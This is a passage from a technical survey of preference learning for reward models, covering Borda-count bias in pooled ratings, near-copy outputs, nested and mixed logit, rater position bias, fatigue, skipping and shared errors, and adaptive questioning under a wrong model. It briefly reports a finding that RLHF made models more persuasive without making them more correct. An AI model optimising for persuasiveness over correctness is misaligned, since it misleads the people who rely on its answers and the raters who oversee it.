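Even without copies, and even with pairs, a pooled reward model doesn't learn the average utility of an output. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive. The rater's identity is the most obvious case. They proved that if developers draw pairs uniformly at random and fit the Bradley–Terry model, the model ranks outputs by their Borda count,

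BC(x) = average over outputs y in the pool of P(a random rater prefers x to y).

The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

The reason is visible in a result from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. When developers fit scores r(x) with a small penalty λ on large scores, the best fit satisfies

BC(x) = λ r(x) + average over y of 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))).

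The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the policy DPO produces also follows the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show why this matters with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Low-income students badly need to know about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid, while the high-income majority would slightly prefer not to hear about it. Suppose an answer that mentions the grant is worth 10 to the 20% of students with low incomes and 4 to the rest, and an answer that omits it is worth 2 and 5 to the same two groups. The first answer has the higher average utility, 5.2 against 4.4, but 80% of students pick the second, so the reward model ranks the second higher.

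Borda count measures how high each rater places an output among the alternatives, not how much they value it. For a single rater with logistic errors, the error rate reveals the strength of a preference. In pooled data, a 60–40 split could mean that everybody slightly prefers A or that two groups strongly disagree, and the model can't distinguish the two. Procaccia and colleagues give a case in which a third of raters' picks go to a and two thirds to b. This could happen because every rater values b more by 0.69, or because half the raters value b more by 4.61 and the other half value it less by 0.65, an average advantage of 1.98. Other populations give the same picks with an arbitrarily large average advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, comparisons without the hidden context can't even determine which output has the higher average utility.

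The method relies on EUS and EPU, which are averages of utility, so a system that learns its utility functions from raters' pooled picks may maximise the wrong quantity.

One way to detect disagreement is to learn a range of utilities for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which fits a mean and a variance (or a set of probabilities) instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The means explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without labels. Ranking outputs by a pessimistic estimate, near the bottom of the range, also reduced how often the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, from 25% for an ordinary reward model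 to 13% for one version of the method. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

These ranges are useful as a warning, but a system shouldn't use them to calculate EUS, because the method draws each output's utility separately and so would overvalue sets of similar outputs.

### Copies can change the winner even with pairs

Borda count depends on which outputs are in the pool, so copies can distort pairwise data too. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example that has three outputs and three types of rater, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Each type assigns the values ln 100, ln 10 and 0 to the outputs in a different order. The table shows the sum of each output's probabilities of winning against every member of the pool, counting a comparison with itself as 0.5.

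| Output | Pool of a, b and c | Pool with a second copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Output b beats c 64% of the time, while a beats c 45% of the time, so a second copy of c helps b more than a. The copy moves b into first place, although a has the higher average utility (2.53 against 2.30). Showing the original c in twice as many comparisons would have about the same effect. A rule that selects comparisons can therefore change the winner even when the pool contains no copies.

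Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to outputs that resemble others. Each output has a position in a space of features, and its weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other output in the pool. The weight of a comparison is the product of the two outputs' weights. A near-copy therefore takes most of its weight from the output it resembles. If c and its copy each get half of c's original weight, the weighted win rates return to 0.53 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.47 for c. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, given enough comparisons, adding a copy changes the fitted scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original.

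Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o mini wrote. The same model simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies to the data changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art under standard training, but scores barely changed under the weighted version. The case study used one prompt and no human raters, and they say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice. Their proof assumes many comparisons of every pair, but developers often show each generated output only once. They suggest grouping similar outputs first, so that each group has enough comparisons.

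The method depends on features that reflect what raters notice. Changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong while barely changing its features, and the weighting would then treat the two answers as near-copies. The method also doesn't recover average utility. In the Pell Grant example, which has only two outputs, it would still rank the wrong one first.

### Picks from three reveal what pairs hide

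Larger sets cause errors in a pooled logistic model, but they also contain the information needed to correct those errors. Xu and colleagues describe three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of all people prefer dogs, and cat lovers don't care which word they see, every pair splits 50–50. The same would happen if the messages named three unrelated, equally popular animals. Only a question with all three messages distinguishes the two cases, because "dog" gets half the picks when the other messages both mean "cat" and a third when the animals are unrelated.

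*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this. It assumes that utilities across the population follow a joint normal distribution, in which liking one output can be correlated with liking or disliking another. Infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise win rates, but best-of-three picks determine the distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale that affect no choices.

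Learning the extra information takes many answers. Estimating every correlation among n outputs to within ε requires at least on the order of n²/ε² answers, or about a million for 100 outputs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Their algorithm comes close to that rate in n and ε, but its guarantee gets worse with the 24th power of the probability of the rarest ordering. For a pool of new text outputs, a developer would have to learn correlations between features rather than between individual outputs.

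In one artificial test with strong correlations, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues had each model predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. The logistic model and a correlated model trained on pairs were right about half the time, while the correlated model trained on best-of-three data was right 79% of the time. The gains were much smaller on real data. For one set of sushi rankings, the correlated model was right 68% of the time and the logistic model 66%, and on film ratings the two were about equal. Ignoring correlations may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when most people agree on which items are good.

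The sushi data also provide a rare test of sets that maximise error-free EUS, using rankings from real people. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues computed the best menu of two under each model. Under the logistic model, it was two kinds of tuna, because that model treats tastes for different items as independent and so favours the most popular items. Under the correlated model trained on best-of-three picks, it was sea urchin and one kind of tuna, because opinions on sea urchin vary widely and people who like it tend to like tuna less. The correlated model's menus of two and three included more people's favourites than the logistic model's did. The test measured whether people would find something they liked, not how much a system would learn from their picks.

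*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. If each rater answers only a limited number of questions, pairs can't identify the hidden preferences in a population, even with unlimited raters, but incomplete rankings of three or more outputs can. This gives developers a reason to collect rankings of some larger sets even when raters could compare pairs more quickly.

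### Models that drop IIA

Nested logit deals with copies directly. As *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) explains, it puts similar options into groups called nests and can be read as a choice in two stages, first of a nest and then of an option within it. If m is the nest that contains x, and V_m is the sum of exp(γu(y)/λ) over the outputs y in that nest, then

P(x | S) = [V_m^λ / Σ_n V_n^λ] × [exp(γu(x)/λ) / V_m].

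When λ = 1, this is the ordinary logistic model. As λ approaches 0, raters pick from a nest of identical outputs no more often than they would if it held only one of them. When an output is removed from the set, most raters who would have picked it pick another from its nest instead. *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026) calls this difference from the logistic model crucial.

The developer has to decide which outputs belong together and estimate λ. In the first example, the picks from two A outputs and one B tell us only that

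u(A) − u(B) + λ ln 2 = ln(3/2).

B scores 0.29 higher when λ = 1, and A scores 0.41 higher when λ is near 0. No number of such sets would answer the question, but a few pairs with one output of each type would. A developer who uses nested logit should therefore vary how many similar outputs appear together. A simpler option is to group the pool by similarity and show at most one output from each group, although raters then can't say which version they prefer.

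Mixed logit deals with disagreement. It assumes that each rater follows the logistic model with their own parameters w, drawn from a distribution f(w) over the population:

P(x | S) = ∫ P(x | S, w) f(w) dw.

A Bayesian system already uses the same average to predict a new rater's pick. But if the system updates one belief on everybody's answers, that belief narrows towards a single w, as if all the raters were the same person. In a mixed logit, f(w) describes real differences between people, so it stays wide no matter how many raters answer.

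Mixed logit can approximate any model in which people maximise a randomly varying utility, but only if the right parameters vary. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari et al., 2026) applies it to language models by letting the strength of preferences vary while everybody shares the same underlying ranking. On PRISM, a dataset built to capture different values, this raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4, from 51% to between 60% and 62%, depending on the assumed distribution of preference strength. Training took 2% to 10% longer. On Anthropic's data, however, one of the two distributions did much worse than ordinary DPO (58% compared with 69% for the same model).

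Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model disagreement about which qualities matter, so it can't solve the problem in the example with types A and B. At any strength of preference, the logistic model predicts more picks for the output with the higher utility, so an average of 40% for B and 30% for each A output still implies that B is better.

### A separate belief for each rater

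If the system knows who gave each answer, it can keep a separate belief for every rater. It starts with f(w) as its belief about a new rater and updates only on that person's answers. The earlier sections on choosing a set then apply to each rater, without pooling answers across raters. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) do something similar for language models in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They infer a hidden variable for each user and give it to the reward model as an input.

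The drawback is that each person must answer enough questions. With the two types above and raters who pick their favourite type 80% of the time, two consistent answers raise the probability that a rater likes A from 60% to 96%. Realistic utility functions have many more parameters, and the estimate for a rater who answers only one or two questions will stay close to the population average. The system must also start with a reasonable f(w), and learning it from earlier raters again requires larger sets.

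Keeping a separate belief for each rater doesn't solve the problem of copies. Suppose one rater values A at 1 and B at 0, γ = 1, and the system repeatedly shows A twice and B once. If the rater treats the copies as one option, they pick B 27% of the time, but the logistic model predicts 16%. The system therefore overweights each pick of B and underweights each pick of A. On average it still learns that this rater prefers A, but only about a third as fast as it would from showing each output once. The system needs both a separate belief for each rater and a choice model or selection rule that deals with copies.

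When there are too few answers for this, developers can look for a small number of rater types. Chidambaram and colleagues adapt expectation–maximisation to DPO, alternating between estimating each rater's type and retraining one language model per type on the raters who probably belong to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists hidden rater types among the field's unsolved problems.

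A developer who must deploy a single policy for everybody still has to choose a compromise. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret of any type. In the Pell Grant example this favours mentioning the grant, because no student then loses more than 1, whereas low-income students lose 8 if it is left out. Another method is to use a maximal lottery, a mix of outputs that raters prefer to any other mix at least half the time. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), adding a third option made an RLHF policy switch almost entirely from one of the original two to the other, but the lottery hardly changed. That stability is valuable when a pool may contain near-copies. But a maximal lottery considers only how many raters prefer each output, not how strongly, so in the Pell Grant example it would leave the grant out.

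## Raters who are swayed by the set, skip outputs or misjudge them

Keeping a separate belief for each rater accounts for disagreement between raters, but it still assumes that each rater's picks reflect that rater's utilities. Often they may not, because the other outputs in the set can sway a rater, raters may skip some outputs, and the output that looks best may not be the best. If the system keeps applying Bayes' rule with the wrong choice model, it can become more confident in a false conclusion.

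### When a third answer changes the choice between two

Suppose a chatbot has written a 100-word answer to a question and a more detailed 300-word one. Adding a third answer can change how often people pick each of the first two.

| Effect | Third answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Another 300-word answer with much the same content | It takes picks mainly from the first 300-word answer |
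| Attraction | A 400-word answer with less useful detail than the 300-word one, but more than the short one | More raters pick the 300-word answer, which is clearly better than the new one |
| Compromise | A 1,000-word answer with even more detail | More raters pick the 300-word answer, which is now in the middle |

The similarity effect is the problem of near-copies again, and nested logit can represent it. But the attraction and compromise effects, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes as classic, violate regularity in the form shown here. Regularity is the rule that adding an output to a set never makes raters more likely to pick one that was already there. Every choice model discussed so far, including nested and mixed logit, implies regularity, so none of them can reproduce these effects with any parameters.

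Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, demonstrated the attraction effect with 153 business students, who chose among cars, beers, restaurants and other products, each described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The decoy cost $1.80 and was rated 40, so it was clearly worse than the first beer but not clearly worse than the second. Only about 2% of choices went to decoys, but adding one raised the share of choices going to the product that beat it by an average of 9.2 percentage points when different groups chose with and without the decoy. When the same students chose again two weeks later without the decoy, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier choices.

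A system that ignored an effect of that size would learn a preference that raters don't have. If raters value two outputs equally and a decoy moves the split from 50–50 to 59–41, the logistic model gives a difference in utility of ln(59/41)/γ, or 0.36/γ. More answers to the same question would reduce the uncertainty of this estimate without correcting the error.

However, the attraction effect may be rare with outputs that people read or look at. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with more realistic options, such as drinks that people tasted, and found no attraction effect in any of them. They then varied only the presentation. When a number gave the picture quality of a television, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When a photograph showed the quality instead, the decoy lowered the share from 53% to 35%, though this reversal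 didn't recur in a much larger sample. Raters of AI outputs usually see the text or image itself, so these results suggest that attraction is a minor problem for them. The effect could still appear if the interface printed scores for accuracy and readability next to each output.

Choosing sets by error-free EUS also gives some protection against the attraction effect, because an output that is worse than another for every rater adds nothing to EUS. It doesn't protect against the compromise effect. In the example with three rater types, the best set of three places the compromise answer x3 between the extremes x1 and x4, and adding x3 raises the EPU by only 0.003. Suppose a share s of the raters who want only detail or only brevity pick x3 because it is in the middle. The system then treats them as balanced raters and recommends x3, which lowers the utility each of them gets by 0.5 or 0.4.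 The average loss is 0.3s, which exceeds the gain from adding x3 once s is above about 1%.

Recent experiments have tested the same questions on AI systems, which may behave differently from people. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories and gives a probability for each. Adding one category typically changed the odds between the correct category and its main rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and with 255 categories the factor was 2.2 to 2.8. The study found a similarity effect and rejected the hypothesis of an attraction effect. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) had Llama models rank three answers, then replaced one. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases.

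### Outputs that the rater never read

A rater who reads two of five outputs and picks the better one has answered a different question from the one the system asked. Let S be the set on the screen and R the part that the rater read. Under the logistic model, the correct update divides exp(γu(x; w)) by a sum over R, but the system divides by a sum over S. Its belief in each w is therefore wrong, apart from rescaling, by the factor

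Σ_{y in R} exp(γu(y; w)) / Σ_{y in S} exp(γu(y; w)).

This is the probability that a rater with parameters w who had read everything would have picked something from R. In effect, the system has added a false observation that the rater considered the unread outputs and liked none of them best.

In the next example, half the raters want a worked example, only answer C contains one, and γ = 1. The rater reads A and B and stops.

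| Answer | Read? | Utility if the rater wants an example | Utility if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| C | No | 5 | 0 |
| D | No | 0 | 0 |
| E | No | 0 | 0 |

Both types of rater choose between A and B in the same way, so the pick carries no information about which type this rater is. But the system calculates that someone who wanted an example would probably have picked C, so whether the rater picks A or B, it lowers the probability that they want an example from 50% to 8%. Before the question, the system would have recommended C, with an expected utility of 2.5. Now it recommends A, which is worth 2 to everybody, so asking the question has made the recommendation worse.

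Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of mistake in general. They describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that people like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. They then simulated people demonstrating routes across a grid with patches of lava to a robot that made various wrong assumptions about which routes those people had considered. They measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct assumption, on a scale where reaching the goal earned 2.

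| Which routes the person considered | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Some of the robot's list, including the best route | −0.04 |
| Some of the robot's list, but not the best route | 0.23 |
| Some of the robot's list and others outside it, but not the best route | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so most mistakes were harmless, but a few did a lot of harm. In the worst cases, the person chose the worst route on the robot's list, and the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

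These were demonstrations, not set queries, but the first two rows correspond to skipped outputs. Skipping does little damage on average if the rater has read their favourite, and more if they haven't. The third row could apply when a rater also compares the set with something off the screen, such as an answer from an earlier question.

Response times can reveal some skipping. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots anticipate users' needs, included a study in which eight raters compared pairs of answers. One rater took a median of 20 seconds per pair, although the researchers estimated that reading both answers carefully would take at least 60. That rater favoured one type of answer 20% of the time, while six of the other seven favoured it 80% to 100% of the time.

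### Position and fatigue

An output's position can affect raters' choices even when they look at every output. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The direction of the effect varies, though. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering multiple-choice questions picked the first of four shuffled options 20.9% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance.

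AI judges can have much larger position effects. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the model Qwen chose among four images, each of which appeared once in every position. It picked the image in the first position 52.5% of the time and the one in the last position 12.8% of the time.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement beyond chance fell from 92% in the first batch to 60% in the seventh, and the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Tiredness could explain both changes, but the later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students labelled the same tweets days or weeks apart. Working speed had no clear relation to agreement.

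If fatigue makes raters less consistent, γ falls during the session, and a system that keeps it fixed gives too much weight to late answers. Suppose two types of rater have equally strong but opposite preferences between two outputs, and a pick early in the session multiplies the odds of one type over the other by four. Once γ has halved, the same pick should multiply those odds by only two.

Strain might also change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgements in the same direction, in which case averaging over raters would not remove the error. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet.

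### Picking what looks best

Even a fresh rater who reads everything picks the output that seems best, and this favours outputs whose flaws are hard to see. Suppose each output has a true quality q and the rater perceives q + e, where e is a judging error. Both are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If the perceived quality is t, the expected true quality is

t × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

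With equal variances, this is t/2, so half of the apparent gain from picking the best output is error. The highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution averages 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. The standard deviation of perceived quality is √2 times that of true quality, so the gains over a random output, in standard deviations of true quality, are as follows.

| Outputs in the set | Apparent gain | True gain | True gain if the rater judged perfectly |
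|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

A larger set still improves the picked output, but it increases the overestimate by the same amount.

This harms the system more when raters make the same mistakes. If n raters judge the same outputs and their errors are independent, averaging their judgements reduces the share of error in the apparent gain to 1/(n + 1), which is half for one rater and 20% for four. The logistic model already allows for independent errors. But if a confident tone misleads every rater, the share stays at half however many raters answer, and the system learns that raters value a confident tone.

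Existing human data contain at least one such shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Sharma and colleagues found raters more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. Tripathi and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF made models more persuasive without making their answers more correct.

Wu's own experiment shows that people can easily defend a bad answer. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices, but in 200 cases the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They missed 91% of the swaps. One person had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". The study suggests that a convincing written justification is poor evidence of sound judgement, though it doesn't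 prove that the original picks were mistaken, because the explanation page showed only one answer.

Tripathi and colleagues directly tested whether style sways AI judges. They rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. This reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts, but only about 9% of preferences changed when the judges scored each answer separately.

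Developers might miss bad labels if they look only at the usual accuracy figures. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a training set at random, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score almost destroyed what the model had learned, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest differences did much less damage. Raters also seem most likely to be swayed on close calls.

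### Preferences that form during the question

In all these failures, the rater has a preference that the pick misrepresents. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that sometimes the rater has no such preference, or constructs one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to the rater having no real preference and 32% to the rater constructing one at the time.

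Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency can bias the average. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because those raters tended to see less harm. Part of this may be an artefact, since someone who gives nearly everything the maximum score has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences, and are mainly concerned about value-laden or ambiguous questions.

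Viappiani and Boutilier accept that preferences can form in this way, but argue that a system still needs methods for uncovering them and that helping users form preferences is an important part of a recommender's job. This is a good answer when the system recommends something to the same person a minute later, because a preference formed during the session can still guide that choice. It is less convincing for a reward model, which applies those preferences to other people and prompts much later.

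A system can allow for changing preferences by weakening its belief slightly before each question:

P(w) ← (1 − ε) P(w) + ε P₀(w),

where P₀ is the starting belief and ε is the assumed chance that the rater's preferences have been formed afresh. With ε = 0.1 and a starting belief of 60%, a belief of 96% falls back to 92%. Old answers gradually lose their influence, so the system has to ask more questions to reach the same confidence.

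### What changes to the interface do to the belief

Randomising the order of outputs stops position from favouring any particular output, but position still adds noise. Suppose a rater would pick A over B 80% of the time without any influence from position, and being on the right multiplies an output's odds by four. The rater then picks A 94% of the time when it is on the right and 50% when it is on the left, or 72% on average. A system that ignores position correctly ranks A above B but underestimates the difference in utility by about a third. Recording the position and adding a position term to the choice model reduces this error, because a pick from the favoured place then counts for less. With an AI judge, the developer can also repeat the question with the outputs in different orders. In one version of the test in *When the Judge Acts*, Qwen made the same choice in every order on 46%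 of prompts, and its advantage over random selection was more than twice as large on those prompts as on the full set.

A "cannot tell" option prevents raters from inventing a preference. Lambert contrasts Chatbot Arena, which allowed ties, with an early Anthropic scale that forced raters to lean one way. Forced picks between similar outputs may be nearly random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who had called an output slightly better favoured it again three days later in 17 of 29 cases.

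A "cannot tell" option can also be informative. Of the three rater types, the two extreme ones see a difference of 0.95 between x1 and x4, while the balanced one sees a difference of only 0.04. If raters answer "cannot tell" whenever the difference is below 0.1, that answer identifies the balanced type. The EPU of the pair {x1, x4} then rises to 0.851, the same as for the best set of three, and the rater has one fewer output to read.

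But a rater may also say "cannot tell" because they lack the knowledge to judge. If the system treats this as a tie, it learns to value a correct answer and a false one equally. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't judge" would avoid the confusion. Pressing "equally good" raises the probability of every w that gives the outputs similar utilities, while pressing "I can't judge" should leave the belief unchanged, unless some types of rater do so more than others. AI judges would probably rarely press either button, since those tested by Tripathi and colleagues declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs designed to be equally good.

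Shorter sets limit the damage from skipping. Under the noiseless model, if a rater reads only two of five outputs, three of the four inequalities the system infers are unfounded. But each careful answer about a shorter set also provides less information. Alternatively, the interface can show only the opening of each output and record which ones the rater expands, so that the update sums over those alone. In the example with five answers, the belief would then correctly stay at 50%. This works if the decision to expand an output doesn't depend on the rater's tastes. If people skip answers because the opening puts them off, skipping is itself evidence, which this update ignores.

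Judging outputs one at a time prevents the rest of the set from influencing raters, but they can no longer compare outputs. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each category, adding categories no longer affected the scores, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. With human raters, the system would also have to learn how good an output must be before each person says yes.

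None of these changes corrects a mistake that every rater makes. AI assistance might help raters spot errors, but it can also mislead them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a question about a financial trade that three raters answered correctly without help. All three raters who saw an AI's suggestions, which favoured the wrong answer, got it wrong. This is a chosen example, so it doesn't show how often assistance misleads raters.

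If developers know which features mislead raters, such as tone and length, they can correct for them in the utility function. The system includes these features while it learns from picks, so that their weights capture the raters' bias, and sets those weights to zero when it recommends an output. This requires sets in which tone and length vary independently of quality. It also discards any real preference for a confident tone or a longer answer, because the system can't distinguish such a preference from a judging error using picks alone.

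## What adaptive selection does when the rater model is wrong

Developers can correct for the effect of tone or length on raters' choices only if they know about it. If the rater model omits something that affects those choices, the system still learns from every choice, and the sets of outputs it shows raters influence which wrong conclusion it reaches. Because the system selects those sets itself, it may not show the ones that would reveal the error.

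### Where a wrong belief settles

Let q(S) be the share of questions that show the set S. As answers accumulate, the belief concentrates on the value of w that minimises

Σ_S q(S) KL(P_true(· | S) ‖ P(· | S, w)).

The KL divergence here measures how badly a model with parameters w predicts picks from S, and it is zero when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) traces this result to Berk's 1966 work on data that the learner doesn't select.

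If the model is well-specified, the true w scores zero on every set, so the choice of sets affects how fast the system learns but not the belief it ends up with. If the model is misspecified, every w predicts some sets badly, and the w that fits best overall depends on q, how often each set appears. When the system chooses the sets, q depends on the belief and the belief depends on q. The belief may then be able to settle in several places, and the first few answers can determine which one it reaches.

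### A feature the model leaves out

Suppose a chatbot has a long, a medium and a short answer to a question. The system scores them for detail (4, 3 and 0) and for brevity (0, 3 and 4), and its rater model allows three possible pairs of weights on those scores. The rater wants brevity and dislikes condescension. The medium answer is condescending, which lowers its value to this rater by 4, but the model has no feature that measures condescension.

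| Rater | Weights (detail, brevity) | Belief before | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 1, 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Balanced | ½, ½ | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wants brevity | 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| The actual rater | 0, 1, and dislikes condescension | – | 0 | −1 | 4 |

The rater follows the logistic model with γ = 1, so the missing feature is the only error in the system's model. The next table shows how badly each type predicts this rater's picks, measured by KL divergence in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

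| Question | Wants detail | Balanced | Wants brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long or medium | 0 | 0.46 | 1.66 |
| Long or short | 3.86 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Medium or short | 2.99 | 1.27 | 0.28 |
| Average over random pairs | 2.28 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

If the system asks about random pairs, "wants brevity" fits best, and the system ends up correctly recommending the short answer. It learns slowly because "balanced" fits almost as well, and it takes about 28 questions to reach 95% confidence.

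A system that maximises error-free EUS first shows the long and medium answers, whose EUS is 3.4, compared with 3.2 for each other pair. The rater picks the long answer 73% of the time, because the medium one is condescending. When the rater does so, the system treats the pick as evidence that the rater wants detail and lowers the probability of "wants brevity" from 20% to 2%. The short answer then adds little to EUS, so the system keeps showing the same two answers. After ten questions in which the rater picked the long answer seven times, the system assigns a 98% probability to "wants detail". It recommends the long answer and estimates its value at about 4, but to the rater that answer is worth 0 and the short one is worth 4.

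This happens in about seven out of ten runs. In most of the others, the rater picks the medium answer first. The system then shows the short answer and soon learns how much the rater likes it.

A developer who checked the model against the collected answers would find a perfect fit and miss the mistake, because "wants detail" predicts that a rater will pick the long answer over the medium one 73% of the time, and this rater does. A set of three would help reveal the mistake because it would include the short answer, which this rater would pick 98% of the time.

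### What is left of the equivalence theorem

Viappiani and Boutilier's equivalence proof averages over the system's belief and its assumed choice model at every step, so it still holds when either is false. The set with the highest EUS is still a best question according to the belief, and the calculated EVOI is still never negative, but both results now describe imaginary raters drawn from the belief.

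For a real rater, let v(y) be the true value of output y, r₀ the recommendation before the question and r_x the recommendation after a pick of x. The real gain from asking is

Σ_{x in S} P_true(x | S) v(r_x) − v(r₀),

and this can have either sign. In the example, the system calculates that the first question will improve its recommendation by 0.16. The real improvement is 0.73, because the system starts by recommending the condescending answer, and most picks move it to the long one.

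Now suppose the medium answer isn't condescending and is worth 3 to this rater, but the rater still picks the long one 73% of the time because length looks like thoroughness. The system's calculation is the same and still gives an expected gain of 0.16, but the average value of its recommendation drops from 3 to 0.8.

Asking users to choose from a set can't leave them worse off, even if the system's model of them is wrong, as long as the set includes the current recommendation and users pick what is truly best for them and keep it. This guarantee no longer holds if the system overrides the pick or applies what it has inferred to outputs the user never saw, as reward models do.

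### What simulations of adaptive questioning show

Sloman and colleagues tested this with simulated people who decided whether to accept a gamble, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The system assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. When that was true, adaptive questions led to the same predictions as random ones, but sooner. When the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions across all 200 gambles. The system chose questions by information gain rather than EUS, and the study did not test recommendations.

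In a simpler task, fitting a straight line to a curve, the researchers removed this penalty by multiplying the model's assumed noise by ten. The penalty shrank by nearly as much when they gave this high-noise model the questions that the original model had chosen. The extra noise therefore helped mainly by making the model's predictions less confident, not by changing the choice of questions.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) derives a bound on the prediction error of a misspecified model. The bound multiplies the model's own error by the largest ratio between how often a question occurs in use and how often it occurs in training. If a kind of comparison makes up 10% of use but 1% of training, that ratio is at least 10. In the example of the three answers, if the system never selects a question about the short one, the ratio is infinite and the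 bound gives no guarantee.

Tang and colleagues found that asking questions that resemble those in use helped when the model was wrong, but this didn't fully explain their results. Their best method also favoured questions where the errors from limited data would offset the model's built-in error. In two of three simulated tasks, it predicted best even though its questions were the least representative. The method doesn't seem reliable yet. One of the tasks was choosing when to take blood samples after a dose of a drug, and the method did much worse than its competitors on another version of that task in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025).

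### When small modelling errors stay small

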